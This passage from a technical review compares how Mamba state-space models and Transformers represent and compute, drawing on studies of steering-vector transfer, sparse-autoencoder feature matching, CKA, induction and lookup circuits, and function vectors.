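Equal outputs determine final states only up to an invertible linear map, so they don't guarantee that a rotation will connect two models. Murphy and Brostow point out that normalisation leaves less freedom in the residual stream. Many Transformers divide each vector by its length, up to a constant, before a block reads it. Suppose that someone doubles the first coordinate of the stream and halves the second. After normalisation, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the same as before, so a linear layer that compensates for the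 change would have to leave both alone, and therefore leave every vector alone. But (1, 1) has become (2, 0.5), which points in a different direction even after normalisation. No linear layer can correct this. Murphy and Brostow prove that only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling avoid the problem. (Pythia's version of normalisation permits one further change, which doesn't affect the word directions.)

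The theorem's extra freedom arises after the final normalisation, where the readout can undo any invertible linear map.

This argument concerns different ways of writing down one network. Two separately trained networks with equal outputs may compute them differently, so normalisation alone can't explain why a rotation works between them. Murphy and Brostow show that a rotation and a common scale connect two sets of centred word directions exactly when the dot products within each set match, up to one constant factor. For steering, this means that a push towards each word must have the same pattern of side effects in both models, to a first approximation, and the models' ordinary outputs do not guarantee this.

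The match is only partial. When Murphy and Brostow steered pairs of models from different families, each with its own word directions, the side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. This is a better measure of whether two models respond alike than the 0.72 to 0.78 for rotated directions, which compares two pushes within the same receiving model. Rescaling each model's axes also closed most of the gap between the rotation and the ridge map, so much of the remaining difference is stretching. These results are consistent with the theorem, since the map between trained models is closer to a rotation than equal outputs require, though not exactly a rotation. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the Platonic representation hypothesis may explain the match, but they did not test this.

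### Applying the rules to Mamba

None of these four studies includes Mamba. Sadeghi and Becker's Qwen3.5-9B may come closest, because it probably has the same partly recurrent design as Qwen3.5-2B, the hybrid in Ognev and colleagues' experiment. If so, the transfers to and from Qwen are already transfers between a Transformer and a partly recurrent model. They were not clearly worse than those between Llama and Gemma, and steering directions moved into Qwen worked best. This is limited evidence about Mamba, because it comes from one hybrid that still has attention in a quarter of its blocks, while Mamba has none.

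Murphy and Brostow tested one network without attention, a video classifier built from convolutions. They fitted rotations on 318 kinds of action and tested them on 80 others. In four of five video Transformers, rotated directions from the convolutional network made the intended action the top prediction for 57 to 98% of clips. The fifth was hard to steer with directions from any source network. So a rotation can transfer steering directions between architectures, at least when the networks are trained to recognise the same actions.

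Both transfer rules apply to any pair of activation spaces, including Mamba's residual stream and its recurrent state. Mamba normalises the stream before each block, so the argument for rotations also holds there. That argument doesn't justify using a Procrustes map on the state, because the state's coordinates can be stretched without changing the layer's output. Confusing the two rules could do as much damage as it did with Gemma.

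Wang and Reid have already used averaged derivatives to read vocabulary scores from both the residual stream and the state of Mamba-2, so word directions for such a test would be easy to obtain. A researcher could fit maps between these directions and Pythia's using some words, then use the maps to steer each model towards other words. Comparing the stream and state results would show whether a rotation is enough to map the directions in either case.

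## Comparing Mamba and Transformers without an alignment map

A researcher can split each model's activations into features and check which features of the two models are active on the same tokens, without converting one model's vectors into the other's. The comparison uses each feature's list of activations, one per token, so the models can have different coordinates. Several studies that use this method include Mamba, unlike most of the work on alignment maps.

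### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary, provide these features. For an activation x, an autoencoder computes

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i),  x̂ = Σ_i f_i d_i,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number f_i is the strength of feature i, and d_i is the feature's direction in activation space. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero on any one token.

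Rotating the activation space together with e_i and d_i leaves every f_i unchanged. Stretching the space changes which errors add most to the training loss, so it may lead to a different dictionary. Feature matching therefore needs no map, but it still depends somewhat on the choice of coordinates.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Towards Universality* to compare Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M. They trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each block, which gave 24 dictionaries for Mamba and 12 for Pythia. They then ran both models on the same million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they correlated its activations with those of every Mamba feature at every layer and kept the highest correlation.

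The highest of nearly 600,000 correlations will be well above zero by chance alone, so the study repeated the search with random dictionaries. It also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and two dictionaries trained on the same Pythia with each other.

| Pythia's features matched with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random dictionaries | below 0.196 (99th percentile) |
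| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia with another random seed | 0.725 |
| A second dictionary for the same Pythia | 0.806 |

(The paper's first version, from 2024, gave 0.74 for Mamba, using a different collection of text.)

The last row shows how much disagreement comes from the autoencoders alone. Wang, Ge and colleagues treat the gap between 0.725 and 0.681 as the effect of the architecture. The gap may slightly understate that effect, because Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, which gave each feature twice as many candidates to match. Even so, more than 60% of Pythia's features matched Mamba and the second Pythia about equally well, with a difference of less than 0.05. Individual neurons matched much less well, with a mean of 0.291, compared with 0.078 for the random baseline.

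### Most of the best matches are simple

More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang, Ge and colleagues inspected such pairs and found that most were active on a single token, such as one punctuation mark or word ending. They had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature, and simpler features tended to have higher correlations.

After two models read a comma, their representations can agree because both encode that token, which requires no computation by the models' blocks. Untrained copies of both models would again be a useful control.

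For complex features, the correlation can understate the agreement. Two features may respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Wang, Ge and colleagues found many such pairs with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Features with correlations below 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning.

Matching features also tended to lie at similar relative depths. A feature after block 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one near block 8 of Mamba's 24. Mamba's early blocks deviated somewhat from this pattern, with its first seven matching Pythia's first three. Wang, Ge and colleagues report nearly the same conclusions for a small RWKV model. Kotama and colleagues found no such correspondence between the layers of their larger RWKV and Pythia models, but they compared whole activations, in which a few high-variance directions can hide an ordering among the features.

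### What "99.98% of features" measures

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared one layer near the middle of Mamba-130M with one near the middle of Pythia-70M, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a feature in Pythia.

They ignored the strength of each feature and recorded only whether it was above zero. For a Mamba feature m and a Pythia feature p, they computed the Jaccard similarity,

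J(m, p) = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active),

and kept the best Pythia feature for each of Mamba's 12,288. A score of 1 means that the two features are active on exactly the same tokens.

The best scores ranged only from 0.234 to 0.412. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after looking at this range, and 12,285 features (99.98%) passed. Nearly all the scores therefore fell between 0.35 and 0.412, and a threshold of 0.42 would have given 0%. Even a score of 0.41 is a modest overlap, since two equally common features with that score are each active on only 58% of the tokens that activate the other.

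Whether 0.35 is above chance depends on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features that are active on fractions a and b of all tokens have an expected score of about

ab / (a + b − ab).

If both features are active on 1% of tokens, this is 0.005, and a score of 0.35 would be strong evidence that they are related. But if b = 1, the formula gives a. A single Pythia feature active on every token would therefore score 0.35 to 0.41 with any Mamba feature active on 35 to 41% of tokens, whatever the two features represented.

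The narrow range of scores is a reason to check for this. Wang, Ge and colleagues found best correlations from below 0.2 to above 0.95 in nearly the same pair of models, as one would expect if the models share some features but not others. Thousands of distinct features seem unlikely to all match to almost the same degree unless something common to all of them, such as how often they are active, sets the score.

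The scores could also be too low, because counting any activation above zero gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones. Suppose two features both have strength 4 on the same two tokens out of ten, and one of them also has strength 0.1 on three others. Their correlation is above 0.999, but their Jaccard similarity is only 2/5.

Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no null distribution and suggest building one from random pairs of features. Random pairs would set too low a baseline, because each reported score is the best of 32,768. A suitable null could be built by shifting one model's activations by a few thousand tokens and searching for the best matches again. The shift keeps every feature's frequency but misaligns the two models' activations. Without this comparison, the 99.98% is not evidence for or against shared features.

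The paper also describes the three features that fell below the threshold. One responded to the "External links" heading at the end of Wikipedia articles and another to the slashes in web addresses. The third responded to a mix of timestamps, web addresses and foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after timestamps. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details. But their Mamba dictionary had fewer than half as many entries as their Pythia dictionary, which could also explain the mixing.

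### One dictionary for several models

Even two dictionaries for the same model differ, which limits how well dictionaries can be matched after training. Ognev and colleagues avoid this problem with SharedSAE, a single dictionary trained on four Transformers at once (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, each with around one billion parameters). The study's closest model to a state-space model is Qwen3.5-2B, a partly recurrent hybrid.

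Each model's encoder scores every feature in the dictionary. The method scales the scores so that no model dominates, adds them up, and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. Each decoder then rebuilds its own model's activation from those features, and also from the strengths that the other models' encoders assigned to them. In half of the training steps, the method selects features using only the scores from one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary can later be used with a single model.

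The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When each model chose its features alone, the same feature's strengths in different models correlated 1.8 times as highly as the strengths of features matched after training. The hybrid's results depended on how its encoder was trained. When Ognev and colleagues trained the encoder only on features that the four Transformers had selected, the hybrid's own selection explained 35% of its variance. When they also let the hybrid choose features alone in half of the training steps, this rose to 78%.

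Similar feature meanings across models are better evidence than similar feature strengths, because training directly rewarded similar strengths. Ognev and colleagues generated a verbal description of each feature and scored how well it fitted each model. A description that clearly picked out a feature in one model usually did so in the others, with clarity scores correlating at 0.93. Scores for whether the feature affected the model's output as described correlated at only 0.37. Only about one in ten combinations of feature and model reached the researchers' threshold for clarity.

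### High similarity between models that fail the task

One objection to any similarity score is that two models may represent the input similarly but compute different things from it. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a clear example. It compares two-layer Transformers, LSTMs and GRUs on five artificial tasks, including modular arithmetic, nested brackets and looking up a value by its key, but it does not include Mamba or any other state-space model.

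CKA, which compares how two models arrange the same inputs, remained moderate between architectures even on tasks where every model performed close to chance. The models had not found a solution to these tasks, so a shared solution cannot explain the similarity. The study attributes it to shared heuristics or the structure of the data.

The data alone can produce a high score. If two models have hidden states that record only the current token, with a separate coordinate for every possible token, their CKA is 1, even though neither model can compute anything that depends on earlier tokens. The same objection applies to matched features that are active on a single word.

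The scores were more informative on tasks that some models learned. For nested brackets, a normalised similarity index was 0.90 between the two recurrent architectures and 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the Transformer. But the recurrent models performed much better than the Transformer under the training procedure used, so part of the gap may reflect how well each model had learned the task. Jiang ran into the same problem with Mamba and Pythia, where an apparent difference disappeared when the models were compared at equal accuracy.

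Similarity can also vary sharply within the same pair of models. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a CKA of 0.875 between Transformers before they settle on an answer and 0.274 afterward. It concludes that findings about how models process their input should carry over to other models, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't.

### Copying a pattern through a short convolution

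To learn whether two models use the same method, researchers have to change parts of each model and observe the effect. The behaviour they have studied most closely in both architectures is induction, in which the model predicts B after a sequence such as A B … A.

A Transformer typically does this with two attention heads. The first copies information about A to the position of B, so that the vector there records which token came before. When A appears again, the second head attends to the position that records A as the previous token, and copies B from it.

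Wang, Ge and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Mamba-130M with path patching. They ran the model on a sequence with a different token in place of B and saved one internal activation. They then inserted it into a run on the original sequence, letting the change spread only along chosen paths. If the logit of B fell, the activation that had been replaced carried information about B.

Replacing the recurrent state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10. Replacing any other layer's state lowered it by no more than about 2. Within layer 17, the information entered the state at the token after B, where patching the input lowered the logit by 9 to 17. Patching the input at A, at B or at the two positions after that token had almost no effect.

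This delay comes from Mamba's short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the three before it. At the token after B, the convolution's window includes both A and B, so the layer can store them together. Wang, Ge and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They conclude that Mamba and Transformers implement the same algorithm with different parts, though they did not quantify how similar the two circuits are.

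Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested small models trained from scratch to look up values, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", where the answer is 3. They changed the relevant key, which ruined the answer, and then restored the original vector between the first and second blocks at a single position. The table gives the probability of the right answer for models with 256 dimensions:

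| Model | Original | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

After its first block, the Transformer has stored the key with its value but has not yet looked up the answer, whereas Mamba has already moved the answer to the final position. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed this difference. Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, stores the association where the Transformer does, so the difference does not separate Transformers from all other architectures.

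Arora and colleagues then found that, in nine of the ten versions of Mamba that had learned the task to some degree, the first block's convolution moved information about the key to the next key, the token straight after the value. Wang, Ge and colleagues found the same off-by-one position in a language model. Mamba therefore does associate before it retrieves, but it does both within a single block. Without the convolution, or with one that covered only the current token, Mamba did not learn the task at all.

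That dependence varies with the task. Arora and colleagues also created a task in which a grammar links the key and value, which need not be adjacent. On this task, Mamba without its convolution still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, and it now stored the association at the value across two layers, much as a Transformer does. Removing the convolution also had uneven effects in Jiang's experiments, which is another reason not to generalise from one task.

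### Gathering and aggregating in larger models

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies full-size language models: the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon-Mamba-7B, and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama. It focuses on the MMLU exam, where the model answers each question with the letter of one of four options.

They found the same two steps in all three models. A "gather" head condenses each of the four answer options into the vector at that option's last token. In a later layer, an "aggregate" head at the end of the prompt reads these four vectors and gives the most weight to the one for the correct option. Mamba has no attention heads, but its layers also weight earlier tokens, so the channels that do this can play the same role.

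Bick and colleagues removed the later layers of Llama, and the resulting model scored 66% on MMLU. Disabling either of two heads reduced its accuracy to about 25%, which is chance, but did not affect its performance on tests of factual knowledge. They also restricted the important heads in each model so that gather heads could mix tokens only within an option and aggregate heads could read only the last token of each option. The models did as well as before, which is good evidence that these two steps are sufficient.

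The state-space models carried out the steps less precisely, because their weights spread over neighbouring tokens instead of picking out one. The reduced Llama kept 98% of its score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%. In another experiment, Bick and colleagues built a Mamba-2 copy of Llama one layer at a time. The copy scored 33% on MMLU. Putting back one attention head from Llama raised the score to 44%, and putting back the whole layer raised it to 50%.

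Llamba resembles Llama partly because it was trained on Llama's activations, and it developed the heads in the same layers. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence that state-space models develop this strategy without learning it from a Transformer.

Bick and colleagues note that their finding seems to contradict Arora and colleagues' finding, which they attribute to the difference between pretrained models and shallow models trained on artificial tasks. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Arora and colleagues also found two stages when they looked inside Mamba's block.

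### Function vectors divide Mamba from Mamba-2

A prompt with several examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, can teach a language model a task without any training. In Transformers, averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over such prompts gives a function vector. Adding this vector while the model processes a prompt without examples makes it perform the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2026) tests whether this also works in state-space models.

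They scrambled the examples in the prompt, inserted each head's average output in turn, and ranked each model's heads by how much this restored the right answer. They then added the average outputs of the top 2 to 20% of heads while the model processed prompts without examples. On tasks that require recalling facts, this clearly improved the answers of two Transformers and Mamba-1.4B, but had little effect on Mamba-2. In two hybrid models, most of the effect came from the attention heads. On tasks that require understanding a passage, the results were erratic in every architecture.

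Wang, Tse and Zhu speculate that Mamba-2 learns from examples in some other way. Replacing the outputs of its top heads with an average over all tasks hurt performance about as much as in the other models, so those heads matter even though adding their outputs does not help. The units tested in Mamba and Mamba-2 are also not comparable. Mamba's layers have no separate heads, so the researchers treated each layer as one head, whereas Mamba-2 has many small heads per layer. The output of one small head may be too small a part of the layer to represent a task. Adding the output of a whole Mamba-2 layer would be closer to what they did with Mamba.

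The models also differed in their training data, and even the two Transformers, Qwen and Llama, gave somewhat different results. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports larger differences among Transformers when they compare numbers. In the Qwen family, a few attention heads write the relevant signal, while in other families the information appears earlier and is spread over many components. We therefore cannot attribute a difference between one Mamba model and one Transformer to the architecture without knowing how much Transformers differ from one another.

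### Shared features with different machinery

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes features from the circuits that compute and use them. Evidence that two models share features is compatible with evidence that their circuits differ. For example, a feature that is active when the previous word was "New" would match perfectly between Pythia and Mamba even if Pythia computed it with an attention head and Mamba with its convolution. Wang, Ge and colleagues found both similar features and the off-by-one difference in these two models.

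The studies also examined different parts of the models. The autoencoders decompose the residual stream, which contains the output of each block. Mamba's convolution and recurrent state are inside the block, so features learned from the stream can miss how the block computed its output. Feature matching would give the same score whether or not the two models computed their outputs in the same way.

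Transformer and Mamba circuits can follow the same steps but implement them differently. Both architectures associate a key with its value before retrieving the value, and both condense the options in a multiple-choice question before choosing. They differ in which component performs each step, at which token the information is stored, and how precisely the model can retrieve it. A researcher who wanted to disable a behaviour would need to know these details, because an intervention copied from a Transformer to the same token in Mamba could be off by one position.

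The case for shared features would be weaker if matched features affected the output differently. In SharedSAE, the effects of matched features agreed only weakly, which suggests that this happens between Transformers. To test it for Mamba and Pythia, a researcher could remove one matched pair at a time, each feature from its own model, and compare the changes in next-token probabilities. Highly correlated pairs with different effects would be features that both models represent but use differently.
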